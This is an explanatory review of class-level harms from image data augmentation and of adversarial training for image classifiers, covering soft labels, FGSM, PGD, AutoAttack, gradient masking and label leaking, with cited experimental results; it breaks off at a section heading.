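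*Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people sorted pictures into five classes. Their accuracy stayed high until about half of the object was hidden, then fell rapidly towards chance. Balestriero and colleagues made a similar estimate for networks by showing ImageNet crops of different sizes to six pretrained networks of different designs. On average, the label seemed to stop fitting when less than 30% of the picture remained. Some classes were still recognisable at 8%, while recognition of others began to decline at about 50%. These differences between classes were largely consistent across the six networks, and they also appeared when parts of the picture were erased with Cutout. However, the network results measure only what networks could recognise, and a crop that all six fail to recognise may still contain enough information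 for a person.

Balestriero and colleagues also prove that if an alteration changes the correct answer but not the label, a network that fits every training label must be wrong on some altered pictures. Networks trained on constantly changing crops usually don't fit every label, and the proof doesn't show that they will do worse on whole pictures, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Classes that lose while the average rises

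*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) compared each of five ImageNet networks trained with random resized crops with each of five trained with a fixed central crop, making 25 pairs. On average, 12.3% of the classes in a pair did worse with random crops. Many of these drops could be chance, since each class has only 50 test pictures, but 17 classes did worse in more than 70% of the pairs. "Cassette player" lost 22 points and "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, lost 21. The researchers saw no pattern in the names of the harmed classes.

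Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different lower limits on crop area, from 100% (no cropping) down to the usual 8%, and averaged 20 runs at each setting. Average accuracy rose as the limit fell, but accuracy on "academic gown" dropped from 62% to 40% and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. Each drop is about 11 of the class's 50 test pictures.

A statistical test found that cropping failed to help 4.5% of the classes at the 95% confidence level and 2.6% at the 99% level. The 99% figure is more convincing because about 1% of classes would fail that test by chance if cropping had no effect on any class. At the 95% level, the share was lower for newer designs, at 1.0% for a small vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network.

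The harm can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues kept the ImageNet networks fixed and trained only a new final layer to recognise the 10,000 classes of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. For one class, accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the original training had used random crops. This is an extreme case picked from thousands, but it shows that a network's average ImageNet score can be a poor guide for someone who needs one class.

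Wrong labels cannot explain all such losses. Weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small and does not change the images, failed to help 30.3% of the classes on ResNet-50 at the 95% level. Any method that constrains a network may help some classes more than others.

In *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, Angelakis and Rass (2024) repeated the cropping experiment on smaller pictures, with four runs per setting. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when each side of the crop was 36% shorter than the original, which leaves about 40% of the picture. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when the sides were 10% shorter, and was close to zero when they were 43% shorter. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy peaked at 76.4% with sides 10% shorter and fell to about 21% with sides 70% shorter.

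These declines probably overstate the effect of lost labels. Angelakis and Rass used a single crop size throughout each run, so a network trained on small, magnified crops never saw a whole picture until the test, whereas ordinary random resized crop also includes large crops. Missing information alone can't explain the accuracy on coats either, because guessing among ten classes would give 10%, which is higher. The network must have been systematically assigning coats to other classes.

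### Overlapping classes and ambiguous labels

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, traced much of the harm to pairs of classes that cropping makes more alike. A tight crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". Because the crop looks like an ordinary picture from the class "wheel", the network learns to label wheels as cars. The two classes are affected unequally, because crops of wheels rarely look like whole cars.

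Kirichenko and colleagues first checked whether the errors attributed to cropping were real. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one label, but the original test accepts only one. They retested ResNet-50 with corrected labels, for which annotators had marked every plausible answer. The 50 classes that cropping harmed most lost an average of 5 points of accuracy under the original labels, but only 1 point under the corrected ones. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37.

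Under the original labels, accuracy on the "barn spider" class fell from 63% with mild cropping to 47% with the usual 8% limit. Under the corrected labels, the 8% limit gave the best result. One of the best-known examples of harm from cropping was thus largely a change in which of several acceptable labels the network predicted.

The researchers then sorted the confusions that became more common with stronger cropping. About 53% were between similar but distinct objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, such as a gown and a mortarboard, and 16% involved classes that are practically the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The remaining 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow. Better test labels remove most of the errors between near-identical classes but leave many of the others.

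This account also explains why it doesn't help to stop cropping only the harmed classes. When Balestriero and colleagues tried this, those classes lost as much accuracy as before. In the car example, this leaves the wheel pictures whole but still produces close-ups of wheels labelled "car". Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the classes that the model was wrongly predicting, such as "car". The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under each policy.

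| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% limit for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| 60% limit for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| No random crops for harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Milder crops for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

Their policy recovered almost half of the accuracy that the harmed classes gained under the 60% limit, with an average loss of only 0.11 points. The researchers seem to have used the same validation pictures to choose and score the policy, which may make the gain look larger than it would be on new pictures.

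### Lowering the label's confidence

Another remedy keeps the strong crops and changes the label. A hard label gives the named class a probability of 1. A soft label gives it less and divides the remainder among the other classes. In the method of Liu and colleagues, the probability depends on how much of the picture is visible:

p = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − v)²

Here v is the visible share of the picture and c is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.01 for 100 classes. The value of p is 0.99 with 90% of the picture visible, 0.75 with half and 0.37 with a fifth. Liu and colleagues chose the squared term because it roughly matches how human accuracy declines as more of an object is hidden.

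A soft label stops training from always pushing the network towards certainty about a bad crop. With a hard label, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is q − 1, where q is the network's probability for that label, so training always pushes q up. With a soft label that gives the correct label probability p, the slope is q − p, so training pushes q back down once it exceeds p.

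On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with the usual shifts of up to 4 pixels and got an error of 20.80%. Shifts of up to 16 pixels with hard labels raised the error by 2.19 points. Using soft labels with the large shifts and giving heavily cropped pictures less weight lowered the error to 18.31%. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount regardless of the crop, reached 19.47%, so just over half of the improvement did not depend on matching the label to the crop. The gain on ImageNet was smaller, with ResNet-50's error falling from 22.62% to 21.66%.

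Liu and colleagues also covered 80% of each ImageNet test picture with a square patch. Accuracy was 3.42% after ordinary training and 18.98% after training with soft crops and RandAugment, which applies a random mixture of other alterations. Each method helped on its own, so soft labels account for only part of the gain.

The formula does not account for what the crop shows. A crop that keeps a fifth of a photograph may contain the whole of a small bird, but its label still drops to 0.37. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one curve cannot suit every class, since stripes alone may be enough to recognise a mostly hidden tiger, while a mostly hidden cloak can look like almost any other garment.

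Krothapalli and Abbott had earlier tied the label to the object instead, setting the label's probability to the share of the crop that the object's bounding box fills. On the pictures with the objects painted over, average confidence fell from about 30% to 2%, but accuracy fell only from 6.3% to 4.7%. The network evidently still linked scenes to objects but no longer treated the link as strong evidence. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy also dropped, from 68.0% to 64.8%, probably because the rule also gives low probabilities to small objects in plain view. Training on a blend of three parts adjusted label to one part hard label kept accuracy at 68.1%. The method needs bounding boxes, which only 38% of ImageNet's training pictures have.

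In July 2025, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, tested soft labels on cropping, erasing and added noise. They measured clean accuracy and also average accuracy under 19 artificial corruptions that were not the target of the training. Their results for cropping, averaged over five runs of a convolutional network, were as follows:

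| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cropping | 93.92% | 72.98% | 73.87% | 45.52% |
| Cropping, hard labels | 95.09% | 73.40% | 76.58% | 46.10% |
| Cropping, soft labels | 95.99% | 71.94% | 78.01% | 43.49% |

Soft labels raised clean accuracy but left the networks less robust to corruption than networks trained without cropping. Siedel and colleagues suggest that too much uncertainty in the labels stops a network from learning to ignore strong changes. But soft cropping normally comes with larger shifts, so the crops themselves may be partly responsible.

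Softening the labels of erased images raised accuracy only slightly at the best settings, from 94.86% to 94.98% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.69% to 76.21% on CIFAR-100. It helped more when patches were bigger and more frequent, and so more likely to hide the whole object.

The gains also shrank when the researchers added TrivialAugment, which alters each picture in one randomly chosen way, such as rotating it or changing its colour. Soft cropping then gained only 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100, down from 0.90 and 1.43. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the gain fell less, from 1.44 points to 1.10. Softening the labels for TrivialAugment's own alterations did not reliably improve results on any of the three datasets. Siedel and colleagues conclude that soft labels are worth using mainly when one kind of alteration dominates the training.

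### Protecting the informative region

The label can also stay as it is if the program avoids hiding what supports it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *IPF-RDA*, published such a method in September 2025. For erasing, it works as follows:

1. Before the main training, a search finds a small set of pixels in each picture where slight changes make an existing classifier give the wrong answer. A pixel gets a higher importance score if a smaller change is enough.
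2. The program adds up the scores inside every possible patch position and finds the value that 60% of the positions fall below.
3. During training, it draws a random patch and redraws it until the patch's total is no higher than that value.

The program can therefore erase many different regions but avoids the most important ones. The search takes about 2.5 hours on a graphics processor and is needed only once per dataset.

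With ResNet-18, protection reduced Random Erasing's error from 4.31% to 3.63% on CIFAR-10, from 24.03% to 21.61% on CIFAR-100, and from 36.00% to 28.58% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, unprotected erasing was worse than no erasing, which gave an error of 22.46%. The gain on CIFAR-10 may be overstated, because 4.31% is the same error that Zhong and colleagues reported in 2017 from a weaker baseline. If the figure is theirs, better basic training accounts for part of the difference.

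A more informative comparison is across patch sizes. For Cutout on CIFAR-10, protection lowered the error by about 0.4 points with squares 8 pixels wide, 0.8 points at 16 pixels and 1.2 points at 24. This pattern would be expected if erasing sometimes makes the label wrong, since larger squares are more likely to hide everything that identifies the object. The unprotected figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gain, but a constant difference would not make the gain grow with patch size. The size of the gain is less certain, because *IPF-RDA* reports errors of 3.14%, 3.22% and 3.58% for protected Cutout with the same network and dataset in different comparisons. That spread is wider than many of the improvements the paper reports.

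These results seem to conflict with AdvMask, which improves accuracy by covering sensitive points found in a similar way. Both findings can be true if AdvMask's small squares hide only some of the evidence, so that the images are hard but still possible to classify. Adding protection to AdvMask lowered ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 only from 3.56% to 3.50%, which suggests that AdvMask seldom made the labels wrong.

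## How the fast gradient sign method perturbs an input

AdvMask and IPF-RDA use sensitive pixels to decide where to place a patch. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) instead raises the loss by making almost every pixel slightly lighter or darker, without covering any of them.

### From the loss to the sign of its gradient

Let x be a picture with n pixel values and L(x) the current network's loss on it, with the network's parameters held fixed. A perturbation δ adds δᵢ to pixel i. The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any one pixel:

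|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The hardest picture within this budget is the one with the largest L(x + δ). For a neural network, no simple formula gives it, because the loss bends in complicated ways as the pixels change. FGSM therefore replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation, its first-order expansion. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel i, then for small changes

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

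Each pixel now has its own term, so the best change to one pixel doesn't depend on the others. Where gᵢ is positive, the largest possible term comes from δᵢ = +ε. Where gᵢ is negative, it comes from δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term equals ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g)

where sign gives +1, −1 or, for a slope of exactly zero, 0. The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the slopes' absolute values.

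The method uses only the direction of each pixel's slope, not its steepness. Moving a pixel with a shallow slope adds little to the loss, but the method still moves it by the full ε because each pixel has its own limit, so moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) derives the best perturbation when all pixels share one limit. If the limit applies to the sum of the squared changes, the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient. If it applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the best perturbation changes only the pixel with the steepest slope.

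The method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute all the slopes, and Lyu and colleagues estimate that making the perturbations roughly doubles training time. Many versions add a final step that moves any pixel pushed outside the valid range, usually 0 to 1, back to the nearest valid value, so a pixel that is already black cannot get darker. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) include this step in their definition of the method in *Adversarial Training*.

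### A worked example with four pixels

In this example, a classifier multiplies each of four pixels by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The weights are (2, −1, 3, −2), the picture is (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), and its correct label is +1. The score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 1.3, so the prediction is correct.

Raising the loss here means lowering the score. FGSM does this by darkening the pixels with positive weights and lightening those with negative weights. With ε = 0.2:

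| Weight | Original pixel | Change | New pixel | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| −1 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| −2 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

The effects add up to −1.6, where 1.6 is ε (0.2) times the sum of the absolute weights (8). The score falls from 1.3 to −0.3, so the prediction becomes wrong. A perturbation proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest change is also 0.2, would lower the score by only 1.2 and leave the prediction correct.

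If the classifier turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the probability of the correct label falls from 79% to 43% and the loss rises from 0.24 to 0.85. The straight-line approximation predicts a loss of only 0.58 because it ignores the loss's upward curve, but it gives the right direction in which to change each pixel.

Random noise of the same size does much less. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.2 with equal chance, the average change in the score is zero and its standard deviation is

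0.2 × √(2² + 1² + 3² + 2²) ≈ 0.85

There are 16 possible noise patterns, and only one of them makes the score negative. It is the pattern that FGSM computes.

### Why more pixels widen the gap

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear classifier takes an input of n pixels and its weights have average magnitude m, FGSM shifts the score by εmn. Every pixel's change moves the score in the same direction, so the effects add up. With random noise, most of the effects cancel, and if the weights are of similar size, the typical shift grows only with the square root of n.

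Repeating the four-pixel pattern to make larger pictures shows the consequence:

| Pixels | Original score | Score after FGSM | Standard deviation from random noise | FGSM shift ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 32.5 | −7.5 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| 784 (as in MNIST) | 254.8 | −58.8 | 11.9 | 26 |
| 3,072 (as in CIFAR-10, with three colours) | 998.4 | −230.4 | 23.5 | 52 |

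FGSM reverses the prediction at every image size. Random noise reverses it one time in 16 with four pixels and almost never with 100, because the score would have to fall by nearly eight standard deviations. A classifier can therefore be very reliable under random noise but fail completely under a computed perturbation of the same size per pixel.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. On CIFAR-10, FGSM with ε = 0.1 made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of the test pictures, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. On an ImageNet photograph, a change about as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed a network's label. These results fit the linear explanation but don't prove it, because a one-step attack succeeds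 whenever the loss rises far enough along the chosen direction, even if the rise is far from linear.

### Logistic regression, where the method is exact

For one kind of model the straight-line argument involves no approximation. Logistic regression is the classifier of the worked example with a constant b, the bias, added to the score. With labels y = +1 or −1, its loss is

L(x) = softplus(−y(w·x + b)), where softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

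Here w·x is the weighted sum of the pixels, and y(w·x + b) is called the margin. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence.

1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is −y · σ(−y(w·x + b)) · w. The middle factor is always positive, so the gradient's sign is −y · sign(w).
2. FGSM therefore adds δ = −εy · sign(w).
3. Since w·sign(w) = ‖w‖₁ and y² = 1, the margin changes by y(w·δ) = −ε‖w‖₁.
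4. Putting the new margin into the loss gives

L(x + δ) = softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

No other perturbation within the budget can raise the loss more. Softplus always increases with its input, here the negative margin, so the loss is highest when the margin is lowest. The margin is linear in the pixels, and Chan (2020) proves in lecture notes that no permitted change can lower a linear score by more than ε‖w‖₁.

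The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues printed, softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), has y in the wrong place. It is correct for y = +1 but not for y = −1. Suppose a picture with label −1 has a score of −1.3 under the weights above, so its ordinary loss is 0.24. After the perturbation, the correct formula gives a loss of 0.85, the same as in the worked example. The printed formula gives 0.05, which would mean that the attack had made the picture easier. Later papers have y in the right place, including *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026). The error doesn't affect FGSM itself, which takes its signs from the actual gradient.

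Goodfellow and colleagues tested the exact attack on a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the perturbed ones at ε = 0.25.

### How this differs from an L1 penalty

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles the L1 penalty, a common device for keeping weights small, which adds a multiple λ of ‖w‖₁ to the loss:

with an L1 penalty: softplus(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁

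with FGSM: softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

Unlike the L1 penalty, FGSM's term sits inside the softplus, which is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. At a fixed margin, the FGSM loss rises with ‖w‖₁ at a rate of ε · σ(ε‖w‖₁ − margin). This rate is about 0.11 for the four-pixel picture. With the same weights, it is less than 0.0001 for a picture with a margin of 10. The L1 penalty rises at the rate λ whatever the picture's margin.

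A model cannot offset FGSM's term just by becoming more confident. Multiplying all four weights by ten raises the margin to 13, but it also raises the attack's effect to 16, so the perturbed loss climbs from 0.85 to about 3. The model has to shift weight towards pixels whose values differ between the classes by more than the attack can change them. Goodfellow and colleagues note that when no such weights exist, training on perturbed inputs makes a poor fit worse.

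Zuo (2018), in *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion from the statistics of large samples. The strength of FGSM's penalty scales with the average size of the model's errors, while an ordinary penalty's strength is fixed in advance. Zuo also found that FGSM adds a bias when positive and negative errors do not balance out across the inputs, but left open whether this bias helps or harms.

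The term still influences which weights the model learns after it has almost vanished. Feng and Paudice studied data that a linear model can separate even under attack. They proved that ordinary training tends towards the weights with the widest margin on the original points, while training on worst-case perturbations tends towards those with the widest margin on the perturbed points. This holds for any constant step size in training. Convergence is very slow. The error shrinks like log(log t)/log t after t steps, and this ratio is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

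The comparison with an L1 penalty is less exact for neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks successfully on FGSM inputs with ε = 0.25, but an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed normal training but brought no benefit. The researchers explained that an L1 penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do, because it acts as if one perturbation could exploit every weight in the layer at once.

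### Training on a mixture of clean and perturbed pictures

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their networks on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed pictures:

training loss = ½ L(x) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(g))

Each training step works as follows:

1. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of each picture in the batch.
2. It makes an FGSM copy of each picture and keeps the label.
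3. It averages the losses on the originals and the copies.
4. It updates the network's parameters to lower that average, treating the copies as fixed pictures.

At the next step, the program computes new perturbations with the updated network, as adversarial training requires. The old ones would become outdated as the network changes, as would a fixed list of hard images.

Substituting the first-order expansion into the mixed loss gives L(x) + ½ε‖g‖₁. Training on the mixture is therefore roughly equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on large gradients g, and it favours networks whose loss stays nearly flat around each training picture. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (Ororbia, Kifer and Giles, 2016) showed that several other early methods of adversarial training also amount to penalties on this gradient.

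Treating the copies as fixed ignores that a change in the parameters would also change the perturbation. For FGSM this leaves nothing out of the calculation, because a sign is constant except where it flips, so its derivative is zero or undefined. The update therefore cannot account for how the perturbation will change. Goodfellow and colleagues tried smoother perturbations that make this possible, including small rotations of the input, but these improved the network much less. They suspected that these perturbations were not as hard.

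"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" aptly describes adversarial training as "hard example mining among the set of noisy inputs", but FGSM estimates the hardest input from a single gradient, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues' method compares the losses of all the candidates. No program could compare them all for FGSM. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so noise that moves each one up or down by ε has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible patterns, roughly 1 followed by 236 zeros.

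As with cropping and erasing, the label copied from the original image must still be correct. MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read a digit after changes of 0.25. Larger changes can make the digit unreadable. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

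### The MNIST experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks with dropout on a version of MNIST that gives the network no information about which pixels are neighbours. Adversarial training lowered the error on unmodified test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. That is ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and changed the rule for ending training, which now depended on when the error on perturbed validation digits stopped falling. Four of five runs had a test error of 0.77% and the fifth 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. This is better evidence than the first comparison that adversarial training helps on ordinary digits, although the new stopping rule may account for part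 of the improvement. The average was the best reported on this version of MNIST, but statistically no different from the 0.79% of an earlier method that did not use perturbations.

The effect on perturbed digits was far larger. The table repeats the error rates from the noise experiment and adds the average confidence of the wrong predictions, all with ε = 0.25.

| Training | Error under FGSM | Confidence when wrong |
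|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random noise of exactly +ε or −ε per pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random noise spread evenly between −ε and +ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The second row is the most informative control. Its noise changes each pixel by the same amount as FGSM and differs only in the signs, so the gain must come from using the gradient to choose them. This agrees with the calculation for linear models, where random signs have about 1/26 of FGSM's effect at 784 pixels.

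Some of the resistance carried over to perturbations made with a different network. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the digits perturbed against the ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those perturbed against the adversarially trained one. However, all of these test digits were perturbed with FGSM, so the results measure robustness only to FGSM. Training on FGSM can even end up protecting a network against FGSM alone, which only testing with a stronger attack would reveal.

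### Projected gradient descent and the min-max problem

FGSM can miss the worst perturbation when the loss curves within the allowed range. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ raises the loss by δ − 5δ², and that the largest allowed change, ε, is 0.2. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel by the full 0.2, where the loss equals its original value. Two steps of 0.05, with the slope recomputed before each, would reach 0.1, where the loss is highest.

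Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps of this kind. Mądry and colleagues, who made it the standard method, start from a random point within the budget and repeat

new x = clip(x + α · sign(g))

where α is the step size and g is the gradient at the current point. The clip step, or projection, returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the budget. In their CIFAR-10 training, ε was 8 steps out of 255, and PGD took 7 steps of size 2. These add up to 14, which leaves room to change direction on the way. For MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. In a linear model the signs never change, so, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, PGD has no advantage there over FGSM.

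Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form, the min-max problem:

minimise over the parameters: the average over pictures of [ maximum of L(x + δ) over all δ within the budget ]

The attack approximates the inner maximum, while training seeks the outer minimum. FGSM and PGD are two such attacks, and both remain common in 2026, according to Feng and Paudice. Mądry and colleagues trained the network only on perturbed images, without the clean half that Goodfellow and colleagues included. With 7 steps of PGD, each update needs about eight gradient computations, compared with two for FGSM and one for ordinary training.

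This form sets a clear goal because a network with a low worst-case loss on a picture resists every perturbation within the budget. But PGD finds a high loss, not necessarily the highest. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues attacked several pictures from 100,000 random starting points each. The attacks ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses for each picture were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

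Robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack and budget, and it depends considerably on the attack. With the same budget, one PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of pictures correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

### AutoAttack

PGD can also fail badly, making a network appear more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes such failures to a badly chosen step size and to the cross-entropy loss itself. If a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the slope of the loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large number can cause this failure without changing its predictions.

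To avoid these problems, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune:

- A version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. It uses the cross-entropy loss.
- The same procedure with a loss based on a ratio of differences between scores, which stays the same if all the scores grow tenfold. It aims in turn at nine wrong labels.
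- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the network's scores, so missing gradients cannot stop it.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks without random components, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. In 13 cases the difference was more than 10 percentage points. For one CIFAR-10 defence, the first attack left accuracy at 89.48%, while FAB reduced it to zero. Adversarial training with PGD held up much better. The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

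Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. It gives only an upper limit on a network's worst-case accuracy, because all four of its attacks may miss a perturbation that would fool the network. For one MNIST network in their comparison, accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32%.

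## Why FGSM training can protect against FGSM alone

FGSM training takes much less computation than PGD training, and it should work as well if the network's loss is nearly linear within the budget around each training picture. FGSM then finds nearly the worst perturbation that the budget allows, so a network with a low loss on FGSM pictures also has a low loss under every other permitted perturbation, including those that PGD finds.

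The argument holds only if the loss is nearly linear around each input and FGSM remains a strong attack as training changes the network's weights. Both conditions seem to hold early in training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM at first raised the loss of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 about as much as PGD did. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports the same for a ResNet-18, whose average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under FGSM for about 23 epochs.

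FGSM training doesn't force the loss to stay linear. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a flexible network can reach a low loss on FGSM pictures either by resisting every permitted perturbation or by making its loss curve so sharply near the training pictures that the gradient leads FGSM to a harmless perturbation. The training loss is low in both cases because it depends only on the perturbations that FGSM finds.

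A version of the earlier one-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose that changing a pixel by δ raises the loss by c(δ − 5δ²), where c is a positive number that depends on the weights, and that ε is 0.2. FGSM moves the pixel by 0.2, which doesn't change the loss for any value of c. Moving it by 0.1, half the permitted amount, raises the loss by 0.05c. If c grows to 20, this smaller change raises the loss by 1, while the loss on the FGSM picture stays the same.

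### Gradient masking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended one-step adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on batches of half clean and half perturbed images. They generated the perturbations with a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. The table gives accuracy with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

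| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Several steps towards the least likely label | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| FGSM repeated in small steps | 26.4% | 23.5% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 47 points under the one-step attack but gave almost no protection against multi-step attacks.

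Tramèr and colleagues examined the same network and traced the failure to gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations exist but the gradient no longer points towards them. On an ordinary network, the one-step attack reached 19% of the highest loss that a multi-step attack could produce, but on the adversarially trained network it reached only 7%. Adversarial training had not made the gradients small, as their average size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 after ordinary training. The one-pixel example behaves the same way, since c is also the slope at the original picture.

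Taking a small random step before the gradient step exposed the masking. Tramèr and colleagues used half of the perturbation budget to move every pixel up or down at random, and the other half for a gradient step. The adversarially trained network's error rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Using both halves for gradient steps gave an error of only 58.3%, so a random first step was more effective than one based on the gradient at the original picture. On the ordinary network, two gradient steps raised the error more than a random step followed by a gradient step.

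Perturbations transferred between networks also showed that training had weakened the attack. The adversarially trained network had an error of 36.3% on perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v4, compared with 26.6% on its own. Perturbations computed on the trained network were also less effective against the undefended Inception v4, giving it an error of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for those computed on an ordinary Inception v3.

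To remedy this, Tramèr and colleagues computed some of the training perturbations on other, fixed networks, whose gradients training cannot change. This reduced the worst error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%, but it did not help against multi-step attacks that used the network's own gradients.

### Label leaking

FGSM can also make a picture easier to classify by revealing its label. In logistic regression, it adds the same pattern to every picture labelled +1 and the exact opposite pattern to every picture labelled −1. A more flexible classifier could learn to recognise the two patterns and ignore the rest of the picture.

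Kurakin and colleagues found signs of this on ImageNet and named it label leaking. A network trained with FGSM classified 76.6% of clean pictures correctly but 88.7% of those perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 8/255, although a real attack should never raise accuracy. The effect disappeared when they used the attack based on the least likely label, which doesn't need the correct label, or a multi-step attack, whose patterns are less predictable. When they retested the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues at ε = 0.3, it leaked 79 labels in 10,000 digits, too few to explain most of its resistance to FGSM.

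Using the correct label may not be the whole cause. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise in accuracy when the attack had no access to the correct labels. It found that small steps in the attack direction sometimes lowered the loss in networks trained on one-step attacks. This is a form of gradient masking, so the two failures may often occur together.

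### Catastrophic overfitting

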